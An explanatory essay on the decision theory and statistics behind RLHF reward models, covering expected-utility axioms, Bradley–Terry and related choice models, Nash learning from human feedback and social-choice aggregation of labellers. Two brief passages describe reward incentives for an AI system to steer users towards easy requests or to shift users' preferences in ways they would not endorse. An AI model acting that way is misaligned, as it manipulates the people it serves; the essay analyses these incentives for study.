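If someone's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function u on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. Any other function that does this has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

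Suppose someone choosing a holiday ranks a week in Rome best, a week in Lisbon second and a week at home worst. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between Rome and home is exactly as good as Lisbon. If that gamble has a 70% chance of Rome, Lisbon has a utility of 0.7. Independence then allows us to replace Lisbon with this gamble inside any larger lottery, so an even chance of Lisbon or home is as good as a 35% chance of Rome and a 65% chance of home. Every lottery over the three outcomes can be reduced in this way to a gamble between Rome and home, and the lottery with the higher chance of Rome is preferred.

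The scale and origin are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rome, Lisbon and home could equally have utilities of 30, 24 and 10. In both versions, the step from home to Lisbon is 7/3 as large as the step from Lisbon to Rome.

The 0.7 can reflect attitude to risk as well as how much the traveller likes Lisbon. Someone who likes Lisbon only half as much as Rome might also answer 0.7 because she hates taking chances. Leonard Savage warned against confusing this utility with the older notion of utility without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept"; *Expected utility* (2002) quotes both. HET Website's *The Early Debates* also calls it misleading to treat the number as a measure of preference in general.

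### Hard cases for the axioms

Real preferences may not satisfy the four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice and lists incommensurable goods, infinite value and aversion to risk among the main challenges to it.

Incommensurable goods can make preferences incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a rich country with no political freedom. She may have no preference without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a small extra payment for staying would make her prefer to stay. If she still can't say which is better, the options are incomparable to her. Learning more or thinking longer resolves some of these cases, but others may never be resolved, such as a choice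 between losing the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda.

The main defence of completeness is that a person with such gaps in her preferences can be exploited. She starts with the democracy and the extra payment, swaps them for emigration because she does not prefer either, then swaps emigration for the democracy without the payment, which is worse than what she had at the start. Johan Gustafsson developed this argument in 2022. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen replied in 2023 that she is safe if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up. The reply works, but she has to remember what she gave up, and her choices then depend on her past as well as her current options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require completeness, and they cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in real people.

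Labellers who may not abstain may have to choose before they have finished judging. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this general problem "decisional inescapability". Sometimes no set of scores fits the resulting data. Suppose labellers split evenly between a cautious reply and a practical reply about a legal dispute, and still split evenly after someone corrects a clumsy sentence in the practical one, but 95% choose the corrected version over the uncorrected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even splits require all three replies to have the same score, while the 95% requires the corrected version to score 2.9 higher than the uncorrected one.

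Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the classic challenge to transitivity. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Several participants chose the larger prize when they compared neighbours but the better chance when they compared the first gamble with the last, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had selected the eight participants from a group of eighteen because they showed this tendency in a preliminary session. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that most such data also fit people whose preferences are transitive at each moment but vary from one moment to the next.

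Preferences can form a cycle without any misperception when options have several qualities. In an example by George Schumm, each of three boxes holds a red, a blue and a green Christmas ornament. Someone prefers the first box to the second for its red ornament, the second to the third for its green one, and the third to the first for its blue one. In each comparison, she finds the two boxes' ornaments in the other colours equally attractive. Replies that differ in accuracy, tone and length could produce the same pattern.

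Defenders of transitivity reply with the example of a stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each improvement. She starts with A, and a dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this argument works only if she keeps paying no matter how much she has already lost. Donald Davidson argued instead that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". A reward model's rankings are transitive by construction, because its scores are numbers and numbers cannot form a cycle. If 70% of labellers choose A over B, 70% B over C and 70% C over A, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts an even split for each pair.

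The Port-Royal Logic contains a case against continuity. It tells readers to weigh every good by its probability but exempts salvation, since the smallest chance of it outweighs all the happiness of this world. Continuity would require some mixture of salvation and nothing to be exactly as good as a crown. But any chance of salvation, however small, is better than the crown, and a zero chance is worse, so no such mixture exists. A modern version asks whether anyone would risk death for a penny. People who say no still drive across town to save a little money, which suggests that they find tiny probabilities hard to imagine and do accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain.

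That defence is persuasive for road accidents but less so for limits that a developer intends as absolute. Suppose that, for one prompt, a refusal scores 0, a safe and useful reply scores 1, and a reply with dangerous instructions scores −10. A policy that gave the dangerous instructions one time in twelve and the useful reply otherwise would score higher on average than one that always refused.

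Independence fails in a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Savage later presented them as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, and D over C, because the chances look similar and the prize is five times as large. But A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and on those tickets A gives the same prizes as C, and B the same as D. Choosing A over B implies 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0), and choosing D over C implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both choices.

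Savage at first made both choices too. After drawing up the tickets, he decided that the second was a mistake and switched to C. Other defenders of the axiom say that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than ordinary nothing, so B contains an outcome that D does not. This makes the choices consistent with the axiom, but if anyone may redescribe outcomes this freely, almost no choice could violate it. Some philosophers accept the Allais choices as reasonable and hold that a person may care about certainty for its own sake.

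### Why the theorem does not justify a reward model's score

Lambert and colleagues write that, in theory, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the designer "license" to construct a function that models preferences, but they raise doubts about whether labellers meet its conditions. Lambert repeats the wording in *The Nature of Preferences*, a later chapter of his textbook. The doubts are reasonable, but the theorem would not give this licence even if every labeller satisfied all four axioms, because it derives utilities from choices between gambles, and nobody offers labellers gambles. A labeller who compares definite replies completely and transitively reveals only a ranking of them.

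The gaps between a reward model's scores come from how often labellers choose one reply over another. Suppose 73% choose reply A over reply B and 95% choose B over reply C. The Bradley–Terry model puts A about 1 above B and B about 3 above C, so the scores could be 4, 3 and 0. Always giving B then has the same average score as giving A three times in four and C the fourth time. A developer might accept that trade if C is merely clumsy, but nobody should accept it if C is an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia. The percentages could be the same in both cases, because each comparison records only which reply the labeller preferred, not by how much.

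A policy is a lottery over replies, and RLHF ranks policies by their average score. It therefore uses the scores as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, without having measured them in the way that would justify this. A developer could measure such utilities by asking labellers whether they would rather users always got reply B, or got reply A with a given probability and reply C otherwise. The alternative is to assume that people choose the better option more reliably when the difference in utility is larger, which is a theory about noise in choices and not part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The scores may still train a good model if they rank the best replies highest, regardless of the gaps between scores.

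Lambert and colleagues identify "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured" as one of the assumptions behind RLHF. This is false if each option gets a single number, because incomparable options cannot be placed on one scale, and a good that outweighs any amount of another has no finite utility in gambles between them. More elaborate measures can handle some of these cases. For example, each option can have a range of values, and one option ranks above another only if its whole range is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such ranges, or a separate number for each value at stake, so that a system can recognise a hard choice. RLHF needs only the much weaker assumption that labellers' choices between replies are regular enough to predict from the text.

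### Choosing against one's wishes

The labeller who clicks the plain reply illustrates an objection that Amartya Sen made to revealed preference in 1973. He considered two prisoners, each of whom would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did. If both follow a moral code and stay silent, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, even though each may care only about his own. Someone who looked only at the labeller's clicks would make the same mistake and conclude that she dislikes jokes.

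Sen went on to argue that economists need several notions of preference, including one for commitments that run against a person's own welfare. Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees that choice does not define preference and that many factors shape it, but he wants to keep a single notion and analyse its causes. On his view, the labeller may well prefer, all things considered, to click the plain reply because she prefers to do her job properly. We cannot infer from her click which reply she would rather receive, and a reward model trained on her clicks will favour plain replies for people who never read the instructions she was given.

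Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that one cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple if there is also an orange. Under standard axioms, adding an orange should not change her choice between an apple and nothing, but her behaviour makes sense as politeness. Similarly, a labeller who changes her ranking of two replies when she sees a third may be careless, or she may have learned something from the third about what a good reply could contain.

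According to Lambert and colleagues, some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist and regard the word as a convenient label for habits, perceived norms and legal constraints. Some psychologists take the milder view that people construct many preferences when asked about them. RLHF can work under either view, because a labeller who forms a preference on the spot still clicks on an answer, and that choice may still be predictable from the text. However, the same preference may not reappear under a different question or screen layout, so the assumption that human preferences exist is safe only if it doesn't imply that they were fully formed before anyone asked.

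Albert Hirschman's 1984 essay *Against Parsimony* adds preferences about preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't want it. Hirschman argued that economists should separate changes of taste that need no reason, such as from apples to pears, from changes of values that people reflect on and argue about. Lambert and colleagues cite him for the view that these second-order preferences make preferences prohibitively difficult to measure. His essay is better read as a call to distinguish more kinds of preference than as a proof that they can't be measured. Researchers can ask people which preferences they would like to have. A labeller who enjoys flattery may agree that a good assistant should not flatter, and instructions that forbid flattery would let her apply that second-order preference, which would stay hidden if she were only asked to choose between two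 replies.

### Preferences that change

Lambert and colleagues also say that RLHF involves the presumption that shifts in preference over time and between contexts do not make a reward model less effective. Whether they do depends on the shift. Suppose labellers choose plain text over bullet points 60% of the time in the morning and 80% in the evening. A model trained on equal numbers of morning and evening choices learns 70%, which is a reward gap of 0.85. The morning choices alone would give 0.41 and the evening choices 1.39. The model still ranks plain text first, but by too much for the morning and too little for the evening. If the figures were 40% and 70%, the model would learn 55% and rank plain text first, even though labellers chose bullet points 60% of the time in the morning.

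When a labeller's preferences change, averaging her earlier and later labels is not always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates changes of preference that follow from new beliefs from changes in what people value. Someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because it prevents cavities may lose that preference if she stops believing that it does. A labeller who discovers that a reply's citations are invented will turn against similar replies, and her later labels are then the better evidence, but if she turns against them because she is tired, her earlier labels are more reliable.

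Lambert and colleagues report agreement of roughly 60 to 75% between people and reward models. We can't tell from this figure how much one labeller's preferences drift, because it also reflects disagreement between labellers, carelessness and the model's errors. Giving the same labeller the same pairs again, hours and then weeks later, would isolate the drift.

A reward model handles context better when the prompt includes it. The model can learn that jokes suit a wedding speech and not a diagnosis, but it cannot take into account whether the person asking about sleep is a student or a night nurse unless the prompt includes that detail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a system pursuing reward across a series of contexts has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. This incentive does not arise when each reply is treated separately, as in standard RLHF.

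People's preferences change over their lifetimes, which raises the question of which preferences count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and proposes that she decide by a weighted average of their utilities. Someone who loves quiet but expects to love crowds after a few years in a big city would give weight to both selves when deciding whether to move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it is unclear how to set the weights, and that the proposal neglects the practical unity that makes someone one person. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, survey other ways to choose when preferences change. The problem becomes harder if an assistant can influence how its user's preferences change. Optimising for her current preferences may then reward replies that change them in ways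 she would not endorse, and there is no settled rule for which changes are legitimate.

### Norms and reasons as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give up preferences as the target altogether. A preference only ranks one thing above another, and people construct their rankings from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or humour. They argue that a system without those reasons will extend the rankings to new cases in ways that people would reject. They propose to model a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. A general assistant would aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. It would stay uncertain about what its user wants, leave hard choices to her, and refuse to help her harm others.

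The sleep example shows the gain. The reason for favouring short replies is presumably to save the reader's time. A system that had learned this reason might keep the sentence about coffee, while one that had learned only the labeller's ranking might cut it.

But whoever applies a standard must still decide how much brevity justifies leaving out a useful fact, and a single score expresses that same trade-off. Preference labels also capture knowledge that people cannot put into rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They keep the labels as evidence about the standard, and think a single score suits narrow tasks where people do weigh their values against each other, such as planning a trip or solving a maths problem. The main disagreement is over whether a general assistant's work divides into such tasks.

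For anyone who trains a reward model, it matters whether labels report labellers' tastes or their judgements under written instructions. Labellers who disagree about taste simply have different tastes, but when they disagree about a judgement, the second labeller can check the instructions and may find that the first was wrong.

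## From pairwise choices to a numerical score

Labellers choose between pairs of responses, but a reward model gives each response a numerical score. Long before language models existed, psychologists and statisticians developed formulas for turning choices into scores, to measure such things as the seriousness of crimes and the strength of sports teams. The meaning of a score depends on the formula's assumptions about how people choose.

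### Scores with noise added

Louis Thurstone proposed the first such formula in 1927. He supposed that each item has a fixed score, but that the impression it makes varies slightly each time someone considers it, and that people choose the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If this variation follows a bell curve, the first item wins with probability Φ(r_first − r_second), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the spread of the variation sets the unit of the scale.

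Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 formula gives each item a positive weight w. The first of two items wins with probability w_first / (w_first + w_second), so an item of weight 3 beats an item of weight 1 three times in four. Defining the score r as the logarithm of w turns this into the formula that reward models use.

The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from Thurstone's picture with a different kind of noise. Suppose a labeller's impression of a reply is r + e, where the noise e has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with

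P(e ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t))

Now let T = exp(−(r + e)), so that the reply with the stronger impression has the smaller T. The probability that T exceeds t is exp(−w·t), where w = exp(r). T therefore behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at an average rate of w, and the labeller chooses the reply whose alarm rings first. The probability density for the first reply's alarm ringing at time t while the second reply's alarm is still silent is w_first × exp(−w_first·t) × exp(−w_second·t). Integrating this over all times gives the probability that the labeller chooses the first reply, w_first / (w_first + w_second).

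The noise can have more than one source. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that each labeller adds a personal bias to the true scores and then always chooses the higher total, so the only randomness is in who labels the pair. They point out that the same formula results if the scores are fixed and the comparison is random. If a reply wins 60% of comparisons, that may mean that 60% of labellers always choose it or that every labeller chooses it 60% of the time, and the fitted scores are the same in both cases.

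Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that noise of this kind, unlike real errors, does not depend on the person, the situation or what came before. They cite a benchmark with simulated teachers who make systematic mistakes or give most weight to what they saw last, and say that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong. Their paper calls for research and contains no new data, so it does not show how much this affects chatbots.

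Duncan Luce extended the model of pairwise choices to larger sets of options in 1959. His choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. It follows that people choose each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. Robin Plackett's 1975 work led to a version for rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which people pick the best reply, then the best of the rest, and so on. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%.

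Luce's axiom fails when some options are nearly identical. Suppose half of labellers prefer a poem to a summary, and someone adds a second summary almost identical to the first. Under Luce's rule, the poem's share falls to a third, but presumably about half of the labellers would still choose it. This matters when labellers pick the best of four replies from one model, as they did for OpenAI's first language-model experiments in 2019, because such replies are often alike.

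For InstructGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank several replies, then split each ranking into pairs. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of six replies as five successive choices, but splitting it produces fifteen pairs, and one careless decision about a single reply can spoil five of them. Lambert and colleagues ask whether developers should use Plackett–Luce instead. It would count the evidence more sensibly, but it still assumes Luce's axiom.

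### What a gap between scores measures

The weights show why only the gaps between scores carry information: adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights by exp(c), which cancels. Each gap is the logarithm of the odds:

r_first − r_second = log(share choosing first / share choosing second)

If 99% of choices favour a correctly spelled reply over a misspelled one, the gap between their scores is log(99), or 4.6. If 60% favour the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is log(1.5), or 0.4. The spelling gap is eleven times as large because almost everyone notices and dislikes a spelling mistake, while many labellers can't tell which advice is safer. The gap measures how often the choices agree, so a trivial difference can produce a larger gap than a serious one.

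Even the factor of eleven depends on the noise that the formula assumes.

| Share choosing the first reply | Gap under Bradley–Terry | Gap under Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The two scales have different units, so only ratios are comparable. Under Thurstone's formula, the spelling gap is about nine times the medical one. Both formulas fit these shares exactly, so telling which is closer to the truth would take more data, such as chains of comparisons among several replies.

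Utilities measured by gambles could rank these two differences in the opposite order. Suppose a user would accept a guaranteed spelling mistake to avoid a 1% chance of getting the less safe advice, but not to avoid any smaller chance. Then the difference in safety matters a hundred times as much to her as the difference in spelling. The reward model's gaps imply a ratio of less than a tenth, which is too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

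Reinforcement learning acts on the gaps between scores. If a policy starts out equally likely to give either answer to each prompt, and the penalty weight β is 0.4, then at the optimum it spells correctly 99.999% of the time and gives the safer advice 73% of the time. Lambert and colleagues ask how developers should weigh instructions about healthcare against those about food. The standard loss counts every comparison once, so unless developers add their own weights, a prompt's influence depends on how many comparisons it has and how far labellers agree about them.

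The gaps between scores are hard to estimate because a reply in a reward model's data usually takes part in only one comparison. The network has to infer the reply's score from comparisons of similar texts. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had more than 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models when Sun and colleagues wrote, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average.

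Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a sufficiently well-trained network recovers the true scores up to a constant, provided that the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold and that the scores vary smoothly with the network's representation of the text. Their bound also shows that large gaps are the hardest to estimate. Mistaking a 99% share for 98% changes the gap by 0.70, while mistaking 61% for 60% changes it by 0.04. If every labeller chose the correct spelling, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and only limits on training would keep the learned gap finite.

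### A cycle that no scores can represent

Human feedback may contain cycles. For example, labellers might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Formulas based on scores rule out such cycles, which Kaufmann and colleagues call a decisive disadvantage.

At the best fit, each reply's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Over one comparison with each rival, A wins 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 on average, so its predicted probabilities of beating B and C must add up to 1. That requires r_A − r_B = r_C − r_A. The same reasoning for B gives r_B − r_C = r_A − r_B. The three gaps around the cycle are therefore equal, and since they sum to zero, each is zero. Even with more labels, the reward model will still give all three replies the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

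The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the best fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The model then predicts that 80% of labellers choose A over C, when 67% actually choose C. B would score highest if the comparisons of A with B were missing instead, and C would score highest if those of B with C were missing.

Cycles don't require anyone to be confused. Three equal groups with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce exactly these shares.

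In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) preserve the cycle by training a preference model that doesn't score replies individually. The model takes a prompt and two replies and returns the probability that a person prefers the first, so it can return 67% for all three pairs in the cycle. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output for a pair also doesn't depend on which other pairs were common in training.

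With no score to maximise, they define the goal as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a reply, and its payoff is the probability that a person prefers that reply to the other. A policy is at the Nash equilibrium if no rival beats it more than half the time. In the cycle, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C two times in three. The equilibrium is to write each reply a third of the time, because that policy wins half of its comparisons against any reply.

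The equilibrium also changes smoothly as people's preferences change. Munos and colleagues consider three groups whose combined choices form this cycle, and shrink the group that prefers C to A from 33.3% to, say, 31.3% of the population. A now has a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximises the score with no penalty always writes A. The Nash policy instead writes A and C 34.3% of the time each, and B 31.3%.

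A mixture of replies can beat a single reply more than half the time without having a higher average score, even when the preferences contain no cycle. With the earlier scores of 4, 3 and 0, a mixture that gives the best reply three-quarters of the time and the worst reply otherwise has the same average score as the middle reply, but beats it 56% of the time.

This method is more complicated, and some developers may not want its result. A reply no longer has a score that developers can compare with a threshold, and comparing every pair among ten replies takes 45 evaluations, while a reward model needs ten. In simple versions of the game, the policies can cycle around the equilibrium without converging. Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique, and train against a mixture of the current and starting policies. They prove that the policy converges in the idealised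 case where the algorithm adjusts each reply's probability directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the result as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that economists introduced in 1995 for players who make noisy choices.

In a test on summaries, with a large language model as the judge, the best Nash policy beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained purely against itself beat the RLHF policy 48.9% of the time. Munos and colleagues say that the comparison does not show which approach is better, because the two used different learned models. The game also does not solve the problem of importance. Its payoffs are still shares of choices, so the correct spelling, chosen 99% of the time, earns a higher payoff than the safer advice, chosen 60% of the time.

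### Choosing by results or by decisions

Bradley–Terry leaves open what a labeller is responding to when she judges a sequence of actions. The usual assumption in reinforcement learning is that she adds up the rewards in each sequence. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that she instead judges how far the actions fell short of the best ones available, which they call regret:

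regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

Here V is the value of a position under the best policy, and the formula assumes that actions have predictable results. Suppose a vehicle is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away both have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that people choose each equally often. The two steps forward have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the two steps back have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the steps forward, which is surely more accurate.

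Knox and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid and then compared short clips of its movements. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Predicting 50% every time gave 0.69. When data were scarce, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often, but with plenty of data both models led to it. The game was simple, and people had been taught its rewards in dollars, so the result may not hold for tasks in which labellers can't recognise a good decision.

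The two models agree on a reply that ends the exchange, because there are no later turns to consider, but they differ in longer conversations. A labeller may choose a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when labellers choose this way, the learned score is an "advantage", the amount by which a reply falls short of the best possible one. This would explain why RLHF can maximise the score of each reply separately and still work in conversations with many turns.

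It can also cause problems when developers add up the scores over a whole conversation. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices between single replies, but it rewards a chatbot for each extra turn and so for prolonging the conversation. In grid experiments with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues found that such errors could make a learner seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason.

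### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards fit unlimited data of a given kind. If people choose noisily according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a known amount of noise, comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. They even fix the additive constant, because some of them compare a single step with taking no step, which has a total reward of zero. Labellers who compare two replies make no comparison of that kind, so their choices leave the constant undetermined.

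If people never make mistakes, the same comparisons give only a ranking. Under the formula, the frequency of mistakes measures the size of the gap between two scores, so without mistakes a large gap and a small one produce the same labels.

A ranking of outcomes may not be enough to choose the best action. In an example from the 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has even chances of a loss of 10 or a win. People who judge by results rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risk is worth taking only if the win is worth 11. Comparisons between gambles would distinguish these two cases, and Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons determine the sizes of the rewards up to a choice of unit and some changes that don't affect which policy is best.

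Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring how far apart two scores are from noisy choices relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the real noise differs from the assumed form, a developer still gets estimates of these gaps, but even infinite data will not make them correct.

Sun and colleagues argue that any method will do if it puts the replies in the right order, which implies that a reward model doesn't need to capture the size of the gaps between scores. They propose ignoring the pairing and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a reply won its comparison, then using the classifier's log-odds as the score. They tested this against Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs and found it effective. Their argument is sound if a developer generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, but it doesn't cover RLHF with a KL penalty, where the size of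 the gaps also matters.

More recent work tends to treat the Bradley–Terry formula as one option among several. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each reply a probability distribution over quality levels instead of a single number, and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case under certain assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls Bradley–Terry "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

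### What the labelling format discards or adds

Ties are often the first information to be lost. A forced choice between two equally good replies still yields a winner, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the winner's score rises. The errors cancel only if the network sees many similar pairs with the opposite result. Knox and colleagues let people answer "same" or "can't tell". They counted "same" as half a choice for each clip, which pulls the scores together, and left out "can't tell" because it shows only that the question was hard.

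*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models can give very different scores to equally good replies. In one example, the prompt asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who both won titles that year, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer some correct answers to others for no reason. The paper proposes scoring each reply several times with random parts of the network switched off, then giving replies the same score if the difference between them is no larger than the variation across these repeated scores. On tests of mathematics and instruction-following, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the original scores and was often much better.

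Reducing a graded scale to chosen and rejected discards the only direct report of how strongly a labeller preferred a response. The 60% share doesn't show whether a labeller marked the safer advice as "much better". Meta used such grades for Llama 2 by requiring a larger score gap between responses that labellers had marked as clearly different. The gap then depends on both how much labellers agree and how strong they say their preferences are, so it no longer equals the log-odds of a choice. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if the goal is a good training signal, though labellers may mean different things by "much better".

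A label also doesn't record the reasons for a choice. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's public preference data. None reached 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding four features (length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt) raised the best result to 0.84. Oprea and Bâra attribute the difficulty to reducing a judgement about many qualities to a single label. But all four features can be computed from the text, so some of the missing information was already available to the models.

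A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply doesn't compare it with another reply, but it gives the score a meaningful zero. If the probability of a thumbs-up is 1/(1 + exp(−r)), adding a constant to r changes the prediction, and a positive r means a thumbs-up is more likely than a thumbs-down. These votes can also show that two replies are both bad, which a pairwise label can't. But users judge by their own standards, and those who vote may differ from those who don't.

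Screen layout can influence labellers' choices independently of the text. Lambert and colleagues cite interface research showing that the way options are displayed affects what people choose. If some labellers favour the reply on the left, showing the replies in random order keeps a reward model from learning that bias as a preference for a particular style. Randomising can't remove effects that apply to both replies, such as a small window that makes long answers tiresome to read. Lambert shows interfaces ranging from a full conversation with an eight-point scale to a choice among several images, and scores fitted to choices made in one may not predict choices made in another.

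### Pairwise preferences as a basis for human values

Pairwise comparisons show which of two replies people tend to choose, and if the choices are consistent, a network can learn a useful order from them. The evidence does not support the stronger presumption that these preferences can serve as a basis for human values. Valuing safety, for example, also involves being willing to give up other things for it, and the share of people who choose the safer of two replies does not measure that willingness.

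The main obstacle, however, is what labellers compare, rather than the fact that they compare two things at a time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also starts from pairwise preferences, but it yields sizes as well as an order because the things compared are gambles. Ordinary comparisons can also reveal trade-offs if the pairs contain them. A reward model that added the two gaps from the earlier example would score a well-spelled reply with the less safe advice 4.2 above a misspelled reply with the safer advice. If developers showed labellers that pair and 90% chose the safer advice, the model would have to reverse the order. In typical preference data, both replies come from the same or similar models and often strike the same balance between safety and other qualities, so labellers can't show that they would prefer a different balance.

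## One score for many people

Suppose 100 labellers compare three replies to the same prompt. Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, yet a reward model trained on all the comparisons gives B the highest score.

| Pair | Choices of A | Choices of B | Choices of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 | – |
| A and C | 60 | – | 40 |
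| B and C | – | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

The best-fitting scores reproduce these totals, so B comes first. If C scores 0, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55. The model then predicts that 58% of labellers choose B over A, although 60% of them chose A.

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies this way if it has unlimited data and can give each reply any score. The outcome isn't absurd in this example, since nobody ranks B last and forty people rank A last. The Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable, and critics complain that it rewards blandness.

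### How the choice of replies affects the winner

If the developer drops C from the data, A beats B by 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher. If the developer keeps C and draws pairs at random from a pool in which A and B are equally common, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model that writes many versions of C can therefore change whether labellers appear to prefer A or B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to replies that have many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide which replies count as close.

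Developers who collect several labels for each pair often keep only the majority's choice. In the example, this puts A first, because most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. The same 100 people can therefore produce either winner, depending on whether developers discard the minority labels, which looks like routine data cleaning.

Labellers also can't choose replies that they are never shown. A grieving person may want comfort that draws on their faith, but they can't choose it if every candidate reply is secular. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the replies of 21 language models. The models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preference scores on two broad dimensions of values. On average, only 15% of the sets of four replies sampled from a model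 included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. The team used this method to collect and publish 233,319 comparisons.

### Arrow's theorem and a fitted score

Arrow published a theorem in 1951 about rules that combine the rankings of a finite number of voters, over at least three options, into a single ranking for the group. He set four conditions:

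- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a complete and transitive group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
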